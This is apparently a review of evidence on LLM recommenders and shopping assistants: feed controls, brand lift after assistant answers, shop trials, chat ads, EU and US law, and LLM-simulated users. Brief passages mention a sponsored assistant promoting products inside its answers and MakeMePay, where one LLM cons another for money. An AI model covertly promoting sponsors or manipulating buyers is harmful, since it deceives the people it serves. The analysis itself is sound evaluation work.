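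One matching video a day is a low threshold. Meta also reports that matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users who had added an interest, but that share again includes videos they would have seen anyway.

It is harder to tell how well removing an interest works. Compared with the existing filter, a new method that also demoted similar videos made removed interests 11.8% less likely to reappear the same day and 24.0% less likely at 28 days. Meta gives only these relative changes, so we don't know how often removed interests still reappear.

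The version without special treatment was close to a dummy control, so Meta could have used it to test for a placebo effect. But the paper reports no ratings of perceived control and no test of whether people understood why a video appeared. It therefore provides good evidence of steerability, but no evidence of how people experienced it.

#### More likes, less viewing

People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. Meta didn't randomise this comparison, so the matching videos may have been shorter. Or people may ask for things they would like to care about, such as painting lessons, but watch gossip for longer.

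In either case, a company that ranks videos mainly by viewing time has a reason to limit the effect of edits. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Meta, which also chose what to measure. Outsiders can't check the results because they can't switch off parts of Instagram.

### Buttons that do something

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, which lets people type, speak or tap to change a social feed. A small LLM scores how well each post fits what the person has said they want, and the system combines this score with the usual prediction in a weighted sum, much as CTRL-Rec does. Before calculating this sum, the system removes posts that clash with a stated dislike. A long viewing history therefore can't outweigh a dislike if the system recognises the clash, but it can outweigh a request for more of something. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, the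 LLM found about three-quarters of the posts that matched a stated preference.

Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. Everyone could choose from fixed feedback options such as "spam", and some people also got options that an LLM had written for the particular post, such as its subject or style. When both kinds appeared, people chose the LLM-written ones 76% of the time. With the full system, dislikes fell by 2.74% and dismissals by 1.70%.

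A third group got the tailored buttons without the rest of the new system. They clicked more, but their dislikes and dismissals didn't fall significantly. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the system acting on the feedback. The test didn't include typed or spoken requests, so it doesn't show whether conversation works better than tapping.

An outside organisation can sometimes run a similar test without the company's help. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for the non-profit Mozilla, tested YouTube's user controls with data from 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Volunteers were randomly assigned a version of the button that sent YouTube one kind of feedback or a version that sent none. Compared with the version that sent none, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations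 and "Dislike" prevented 12%.

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants, and 39.3% felt YouTube's controls had no effect on their recommendations. They were wrong about some controls but nearly right about "Dislike". The results are from 2022 and don't involve LLM-based controls, but researchers could use the same method to test newer controls.

### After an assistant recommends a brand

People also ask general assistants such as ChatGPT what to buy, then shop somewhere else, so usually neither the shop nor the assistant's maker can see both the conversation and the shopping. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked the two using a panel of people who agreed to share their browsing and their ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations.

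The main analysis covers cases in which an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had no recorded contact with it in the previous week. Iannelli and Ai checked whether the person searched for the brand, visited its site or opened one of its pages at a retailer over the next seven days. They compared this with the same person's behaviour in three "placebo" weeks, which began 14, 21 and 28 days before the recommendation:

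lift = share who did it in the week after − average share who did it in the placebo weeks

| | Placebo weeks | After recommendation | Lift in points | Lift after a neutral mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited its site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Opened its page at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The placebo weeks account for people's habits, such as checking a brand's site every month, but not for the possibility that someone had just started shopping for a watch and would have looked at several brands anyway. Iannelli and Ai therefore also looked at similar brands that the assistant hadn't named in the same answer. Searches for these brands rose by only 0.6 points, and visits to their sites by 0.3. Visits to their retailer pages also rose by 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the named brands in this analysis, but that difference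 could be due to chance.

Leaving out people with recent contact with the brand makes a large difference. Assistants often mention a brand because the person already uses it, as in "your Netflix download". Across all mentions, visits to the named brand's site were already 1.68 points above normal in the three days before the conversation. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted some visits by existing customers as an effect of the assistant.

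The remaining problem is that people may have become interested in a particular brand just before the conversation. For example, someone whose friend praised Garmin watches at lunch might ask ChatGPT for a running watch that evening, see Garmin in the answer and search for it, even though they would have done so anyway. The lifts were still 3.4, 2.2 and 0.7 points when the assistant, not the user, brought up the brand, but the user could already have been interested in it. As Iannelli and Ai acknowledge, only an experiment that randomly influenced which brands people saw could rule this out.

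They also keep the number of participants secret for commercial reasons, and they report margins of error without giving the number of conversations behind them. Both authors work at Scrunch AI, which uses these measurements in its products and benefits if companies believe that assistants' recommendations matter.

#### From the brand to the product

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, tracked people's visits to product pages at twenty large retailers. When an assistant named a specific product at a store the person hadn't visited in the past week, 2.07% of answers led to a visit to that product's page within a day. The rate in earlier weeks was 0.02%. The increase is large in relative terms, but most answers led to no visit.

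People might have visited some of these products because they were popular with everybody, so the researchers paired each answer with a similar answer given to someone else. On days when people viewed a product page at the named store, 44% viewed a product from their own answer and 1.5% viewed one from the other person's. This is strong evidence that people look at the products their assistant names, although this study, like the first, has undisclosed numbers and a commercial interest behind it.

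Stores can easily miss this influence. Of the visits that followed an answer recommending the store, 89% showed no sign that the person had clicked the assistant's link, and more than half came after a web search. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's influence on ecommerce sales is minimal* describes a working paper that found ChatGPT worse at turning visitors into buyers than nearly every traditional channel except paid social media. Researchers who identify ChatGPT's visitors by their links will count most of the people it influenced as visitors from search engines.

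Neither panel study recorded purchases, so neither can show how much people spent. The studies also can't show whether the recommended products suited people, or whether people would have found better ones without help.

### Randomised trials in online shops

Shops can give an assistant to randomly chosen customers and measure purchases. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven such experiments by a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. In one, 44,614 people asked a question before buying. Some reached an AI chatbot, while the others got an automatic message saying that customer service was unavailable.

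The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. The share of people who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, with no detectable change in how much each buyer spent. But the comparison group had asked for help and been refused, which may have discouraged some of them from buying. In another comparison, customers who got the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.1).

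Fang and colleagues also checked returns and ratings to see whether the chatbot had talked people into bad purchases. Neither got worse, which is reassuring, but many people keep a disappointing product because returning it is a nuisance. The platform didn't share the conversations, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the chatbot informed customers and how much it persuaded them. Three of the five authors had worked for the company or advised it during the project.

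AI-written product descriptions provide better evidence that text can help people choose. When the platform added them to about 45,000 products, many with little or no existing description, sales rose by 2.1% and the return rate fell by 3.9%. If the descriptions had mostly oversold the products, returns should have gone up.

Smaller changes have much smaller effects. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) reports a three-week test of automatic summaries placed above customer reviews. People put products in their basket 0.3% more often and bought 0.5% more often. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports that shoppers had longer conversations with an assistant that asked more questions before recommending products. The researchers wanted more engagement and counted this as a success, but a long conversation can also mean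 someone is struggling to find what they want.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. Visitors saw either no assistant, Javo (a model trained on sales conversations), or an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no assistant and by 16.9% compared with the GPT-5.2 assistant.

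These two figures imply that the GPT-5.2 assistant earned roughly 6% less per visitor than no assistant (1.100 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94). A chatbot could distract people who were about to buy, but this result would be surprising and fits poorly with the gains that Fang and colleagues found. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and didn't register the study in advance. The plan in the paper also counts Javo as equal to human sellers if it does no more than 10% worse, while the results use a limit of 7%. Javo met both limits, so the change doesn't affect the conclusion, but a public plan would have shown when it happened. The trial's figures are weak evidence until someone independent repeats it.

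None of these trials compared the assistants' recommendations with what customers needed. A shop could do this by asking some customers beforehand what they needed and checking whether the product they bought met those needs.

### Advertising in chat assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to an OpenAI help page, ads may appear for adults on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive plans. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* (2026) reported an expansion that would bring the total to 35 markets. Google started showing ads earlier, in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. It extended these ads to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December 2025 (*Just Ask for a Table*).

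OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and are always clearly labeled. If so, ChatGPT differs from the sponsored book assistant, which promoted products within its answers. Outsiders could partly check whether ads influence answers, because people on the Free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions many times with ads on and off, then compare which products ChatGPT names and how it describes them. This would reveal any influence that depends on the setting, but not influence that affects answers regardless of the setting.

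The timing of these conversations makes them valuable to advertisers. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) examined an assistant on Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, and found that people tended to use it at about the same stage as ordinary search, well before ordering. Many have probably not yet decided what to book at that stage.

### Legal duties

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters their recommenders use, which of them matter most and why, and any options people have to change them. If people can choose between several ways of ordering what they see, the choice must be easy to reach from the list itself. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't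 rely on profiling.

These duties concern the system as a whole. A platform could meet Article 27 with a general description and still give no reason for recommending a particular video. The article also sets no minimum for how much an option must change the list, so a company can describe its controls accurately without showing that they have much effect.

Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 26 requires platforms to label ads and show who is behind them. The Act defines online platforms as services that store users' information and spread it to the public. A shop's chatbot that talks privately with a customer doesn't fit that definition well.

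The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers any business that sells to consumers. It prohibits misleading claims, hidden commercial intent, and search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking. A shop could break these rules if its chatbot made up claims about how popular a product is, even if the harm was small.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Losses from a ruinous investment might meet that threshold, but a poorly chosen novel would be very unlikely to. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious.

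Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't reveal that the machine has a sponsor, but it can reduce sales. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, in which telling customers about the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Companies may therefore be reluctant to make the disclosure prominent, although customers are far more used to chatbots now than they were then.

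The United States relies more on general consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which would include a chatbot's false claims about a product. In 2024 the FTC also adopted a rule against fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones. A 2018 California law prohibits companies from using a bot to sell something while deceiving people into thinking it is human, but companies can comply by clearly disclosing that it is a bot.

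## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

User studies are too slow and expensive to cover every design a developer might try, so researchers increasingly use LLMs in place of participants. An LLM judge rates outputs such as explanations. An LLM-simulated user interacts with the recommender, for example by chatting with it, accepting or rejecting its suggestions, or trying to change a feed.

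Using LLMs as raters could greatly reduce the number of human participants a study needs. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky and colleagues had an LLM explain 989 film recommendations under 18 sets of instructions, producing 17,802 explanations. People rated 100 of them. Having 17 people rate each of the 17,802, at eight explanations per person, would have taken about 38,000 participants. Instead, the researchers had 14 LLMs rate them all and collected nearly nine million ratings.

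### Judges that agree on order but not on scores

Each LLM received three films the viewer had watched, the recommended film and the explanation, then rated the six statements that people had rated. To compare the raters, the researchers used two statistics. Krippendorff's alpha measures whether raters give the same scores:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kendall's tau measures whether raters put things in the same order:

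tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose one judge scores three explanations 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. Both judges rank the explanations in the same order, so tau is 1. But they disagree about how good each explanation is. Their scores always differ by 2, a squared difference of 4. Two scores drawn at random from all six also have an average squared difference of 4, so alpha is 1 − 4 ÷ 4 = 0.

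The LLMs behaved somewhat like this.

| Raters compared | Alpha (scores) | Tau (order) |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs with each other | 0.30 at most | 0.662 on average |
| People with each other | 0.043 to 0.111 | 0.077 to 0.240 |
| People with the LLM that matched them best | 0.446 | 0.409 |

Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement among the LLMs never reached that level, and agreement among people was even lower.

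It may seem odd that an LLM could match people better than they match each other. The likely reason is that the LLM's ratings were compared with people's averages, which are steadier than any one person's ratings. As a rough guide, if the agreement between individuals is r, the averages of two separate panels of k people should have a correlation of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.1 and 17 people per panel, the expected correlation between two panels' results is 1.7 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.65. We should judge the LLMs against this figure rather than 1, because even a second panel of people would not reproduce the first panel's results exactly.

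The LLM judges' agreement with people on the order of the versions came from one easy case, the version based on the recommender's real path, which both put last. Across the five versions that people rated, the LLMs' average ratings put seven of the ten pairs in the same order as people's did (tau = 0.4). Without the real-path version, the LLMs matched people on three of the remaining six pairs, no better than chance. However, people's averages for those four versions differed by less than 0.14 points, so there was little difference to detect.

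#### When a literal answer is a poor prediction

People and LLMs differed most on the scrutability statement, which was about noticing wrong recommendations. People rated it highest, and those who agreed with it tended to rate everything else highly too. The LLMs gave it an average below 3, and their ratings of it were nearly unrelated to their ratings of the other qualities.

The LLMs arguably gave the more sensible answer, because most of the explanations contained nothing about how the system had chosen the film. But a judge that answers the question literally is bad at predicting the answers of people who go by their general impression. The LLMs also agreed with each other on this statement no more than chance would predict, so they didn't share one careful reading of it.

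Neither people nor LLMs reliably detected invented content. Both tended to give higher ratings to text that was hard to read, and this tendency was stronger in the LLMs (a correlation of −0.53 between ratings and reading ease). The LLMs were also open to persuasion, with one LLM's average rating of the quality of the recommendations ranging from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on the version of the explanation, even though the films were the same.

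These results support using LLM judges to make a shortlist. A developer with 18 designs could drop the ones that several large models consistently rate worst, check the facts in the rest, and test a few on people. The results don't support statements such as "users found this explanation transparent". LLM judges may also misjudge how much two designs differ. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs' ratings of shopping conversations with the shoppers' own, and found that the LLMs rated the better of two recommenders higher but tended to exaggerate the gap.

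### Testing controls without a user

Researchers can test steerability without people more easily than they can test opinions, because they can run the software to see whether an edit changes the recommendation list.

Carroll and colleagues ran a reachability test of CTRL-Rec, their system for typed requests, before trying it on film enthusiasts. They picked two people from the MovieLens data, a source and a target, and tested how closely the source's ten recommendations could be made to resemble the target's. First, a program searched for the best combination of genre and decade filters. Then an LLM compared the current list with the target list, typed a request, looked at the result and tried again, up to three times. It did this from several starting combinations of filters, and the researchers kept the list closest to the target's.

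Filters alone closed much of the distance between the two lists. Requests cut the remaining distance by about 30% when the lists had started out similar, and by up to about 45% when they had started out very different. The distance is based on embeddings, so a list could move closer to the target without sharing any films with it.

The test shows what someone could achieve if they knew exactly which list they wanted. Real users can't see their ideal list, and many struggle to describe it. Some of the gain could also be luck, because the LLM got many attempts and only the best one counted. Running the same number of unrelated requests and keeping the best result would show how much of the gain came from luck.

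#### Asking for fewer films where the dog dies

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested profile edits on 94 film features: 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". An LLM wrote a profile of each of ten viewers from 50 films that viewer had rated. The recommender ranked 100 films before and after the researchers added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of one feature.

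Half of the films in each list had the feature. The researchers scored each ranking by the chance that a film with the feature ranked above one without it. Multiplying the change in this score by 50 gives the average number of places that films with the feature moved.

| Recommender | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| LLM rates each film | 2.4 places up | 1.3 places down |
| LLM rates each film, and is told which films have the feature | 6.5 places up | 8.4 places down |
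| Ranking by similarity of embeddings | 3.2 places up | 2.4 places up |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that such recommenders are generally steerable, and for the LLM that rated each film, the changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. But few users would notice unwanted films moving down by one place in a hundred. For "the dog dies", films moved by about a twentieth of a place on average. Mamie and van den Bergh's edits also left the order almost unchanged.

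One reason, shown in the second row, is that the recommender used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that often lacked the information to tell which films had the feature. A larger model or a system that looked the information up would probably do better.

The third row shows a more serious fault. The embedding method ranked a kind of film higher when the profile said that the viewer didn't want it, apparently because any mention of a topic makes the profile more similar to films about it. A viewer trying to avoid a distressing subject would have seen more of it. Scripted tests are well suited to finding faults like this before anyone uses the system.

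Scripted edits also make steering a recommender look easier than it is, because they state clearly what the user wants and name the exact feature being tested. Zhou and colleagues didn't study how much effort people need to read and edit a profile.

### Conversations with simulated users

To test a conversational recommender, simulated users must decide what to ask, whether a suggestion is good enough and when to give up. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that simulated users accept most film suggestions regardless of the preferences they are given, while real users reject nearly half. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also reports consistent differences between people and simulated users in almost identical settings.

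An overly agreeable simulated user could still be useful if it preferred the same recommenders as people. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, tested this with nine film recommenders. Real users had already had 467 conversations with the recommenders and reported whether they were satisfied or frustrated. The researchers then ran 200 simulated conversations with each recommender and ranked the recommenders by accepted recommendations per turn. In the real conversations, this measure had ranked them in nearly the same order as user satisfaction (tau = 0.78).

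With an LLM as the user, tau fell to 0.366, compared with 0.143 for an older type of simulator that follows a fixed agenda. The LLM's score means that it put 24 of the 36 pairs of recommenders in the same order as people, 11 in the opposite order and tied one. But 15 of the 24 included at least one of two versions of a ChatGPT-based system that people clearly preferred. Among the other seven recommenders, the LLM matched people's order on only 9 of 21 pairs. Some of those seven had similar satisfaction scores, based on about 50 conversations each, so people's order is also uncertain.

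Bernard and Balog's published scores give little support to their suggestion that LLM simulators are better suited to comparing versions of the same system. Four of the systems came in two versions, and the simulator preferred the same version as people for only two of the four.

Training simulators on real conversations may help. Meshi and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. They randomly assigned a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad recommender that misread requests and dwelled on trivial details. Participants reported more frustration and less satisfaction with it.

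A simulator can learn to imitate conversations with a good recommender, but if it has captured how people behave, it should also express more frustration with a bad one. The researchers used this test, which they call counterfactual validation, on three simulators: one given only written instructions, one that also looked up similar real conversations, and one trained on real conversations. All three were noticeably unrealistic, but the two that used real conversations adapted better to the bad recommender.

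### Simulating people's mistakes

A simulated user can stand in for people in a study of over-reliance only if it makes the same mistakes they do in the same situations. Matching people's preferences or how often they accept recommendations isn't enough.

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong. People accept five of the right ones and all three wrong ones, while simulated users accept all seven right ones and one wrong one. Both groups accept eight of the ten, so a developer who compared only acceptance rates would think the simulation matched people perfectly and would badly underestimate over-reliance.

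An LLM playing the shopper could rely on the chatbot less or more than people do. In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, every participant who saw the wrong cargo figure chose the wrong car. If the LLM has learned the right figure in training, it may spot a mistake that people missed. If it is the same model that made the mistake, it may be even less likely than a person to object. Researchers can instruct it to trust the chatbot, but then they are setting the level of over-reliance they meant to measure.

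#### Customers who never leave

Persuasion experiments have a similar problem, because they need simulated customers who resist a sales pitch as often as real ones do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated and real customers using 2,790 conversations between an LLM sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service to find partners for their adult children. Of these parents, 793 paid.

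Chen took 374 of these conversations, stopped each at up to three points and had an LLM write the customer's next message. A second LLM then classified both the real and the simulated message by how close the customer seemed to buying. Because both messages followed the same conversation, the differences between them can't be due to the sales agent's behaviour.

| Share of customers' messages | Real | Simulated |
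|---|---|---|
| Resisting, among customers who never paid | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering, among customers who never paid | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Considering, after a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Considering, after a sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |

The simulated customers rarely decided to buy when the real ones had not, but they stayed interested when real people were leaving. In one case, the simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent had replied "Busy".

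Chen also told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, which removed nearly all of the average bias. The simulator still seemed too keen compared with people who never paid, and it now seemed too reluctant compared with people who did. Chen concludes that instructions can't solve the problem, but even a perfect simulator could show this pattern. Suppose two customers have written identical messages so far, but one is about to leave and the other is about to buy. A simulator that gives each reply half the time is right on average, yet it will look too keen compared with the first customer and too reluctant compared with the second. The evidence that simulators are too interested by default is therefore stronger than the evidence that instructions can't fix this. The whole comparison also depends on an LLM's classifications, which people haven't checked.

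#### Why the bias doesn't cancel out

Persuasion lift is a difference between two conditions, so if simulated customers are equally agreeable in both, subtracting one from the other removes the bias. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, found some support for this in opinion surveys. Six LLMs predicted how people in 12 countries had answered 60 questions. Many of their errors were the same for every country and cancelled out in comparisons between countries, but the average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points.

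In Chen's data, the bias appeared mainly after sales pressure. Real customers were 41.8 points more likely to be considering a purchase after a pitch than after a neutral question, and simulated customers were 70.5 points more likely. Neither figure isolates the effect of a pitch, because the sales agent didn't make its pitches at random. But the simulation overstated the difference by nearly 29 points, and persuasion experiments depend on this kind of difference.

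The choice of simulator can also change which persuader looks best. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had an LLM argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked them after each message how far they agreed. About half hardly changed their opinion. The rest shifted early and then went partly back. LLMs that were only told to play the person didn't reproduce these patterns.

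The researchers then built a simulator that stores a set of related beliefs as probabilities and adjusts them after each argument. An LLM judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for the plain LLM. The design is promising, but the scores have the usual weakness of coming from an LLM. Because the judge gave real people only 80, it may be missing important differences between them and the simulator.

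In some safety tests, LLMs play both the persuader and the victim. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes MakeMePay, in which one LLM plays a con artist and tries to get money from another that has $100. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a test of AI persuasion on people and suggests that tests with LLM victims may overestimate how easily people give in.

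### A cheap first screen

Simulations are most reliable when they find a fault. If an LLM that can see the target list fails to steer a feed towards it, a person who can't see the list will probably struggle too. If a simulated user asks for no war films and gets five, the developer can fix the problem without recruiting anyone. A successful simulation is much weaker evidence that the recommender will work for people, because the simulated user may have been more patient, clear or agreeable than most people are.

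Simulators can also be useful without being realistic. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) separates whether simulated conversations help improve a recommender from whether simulated users behave like people. For example, a simulator that has been told which film to want may reveal it and make the recommender look better than it is.

Agreement among several simulators does not justify skipping a test with people. In Zerhoudi's surveys, 58% of the variation in errors was common to all six LLMs, so they were often wrong together. Disagreement did help identify which comparisons were most likely to be wrong, so it is a reasonable way to decide what to test on people first.

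#### What would justify more

To justify treating simulated users as evidence about people, researchers would need to use them to predict the results of a new experiment before running it with human participants. Comparing them with published studies is a weaker test, because the results may have been in the LLM's training data and researchers can adjust their instructions until the simulated results match the published ones.

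To test over-reliance, researchers could randomly assign shoppers to recommendations with or without explanations, and make some of the recommendations wrong. They would publish in advance the simulator's predictions of how often shoppers follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. For persuasion, they would publish its predictions of the lift from a sponsored sales pitch and the share of people who notice it.

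Real and simulated users should see the same recommendations. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) describes a design in which 500 real and 500 simulated users each browse for ten rounds with the same interface and recommendation lists. The design compares how often the two groups click and how well their choices match items they are known to like. Adding wrong recommendations would make it a test of reliance.

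Researchers would also need to set a margin of acceptable error beforehand. Zerhoudi counts a prediction as valid only if the whole 95% interval for its error falls within such a margin, as invalid if the whole interval falls outside it, and as unresolved otherwise. With a margin of 10 points, 48% of the survey comparisons were unresolved.

This kind of validation takes many people. Suppose researchers want to show that a simulator predicts persuasion lift to within 5 percentage points, and about half of people choose the promoted product. With n people in each of two groups, the uncertainty in the human result is about

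1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

This falls to 5 points at about 770 people per group, and that sample is large enough only if the prediction matches the human result exactly and has no uncertainty. A study this large is worth running if the simulator can then replace many later studies. But a simulator that passes the test for laptops may fail for investments, where people know less and the sales pitch is different, so each new use would need at least a smaller test on people.
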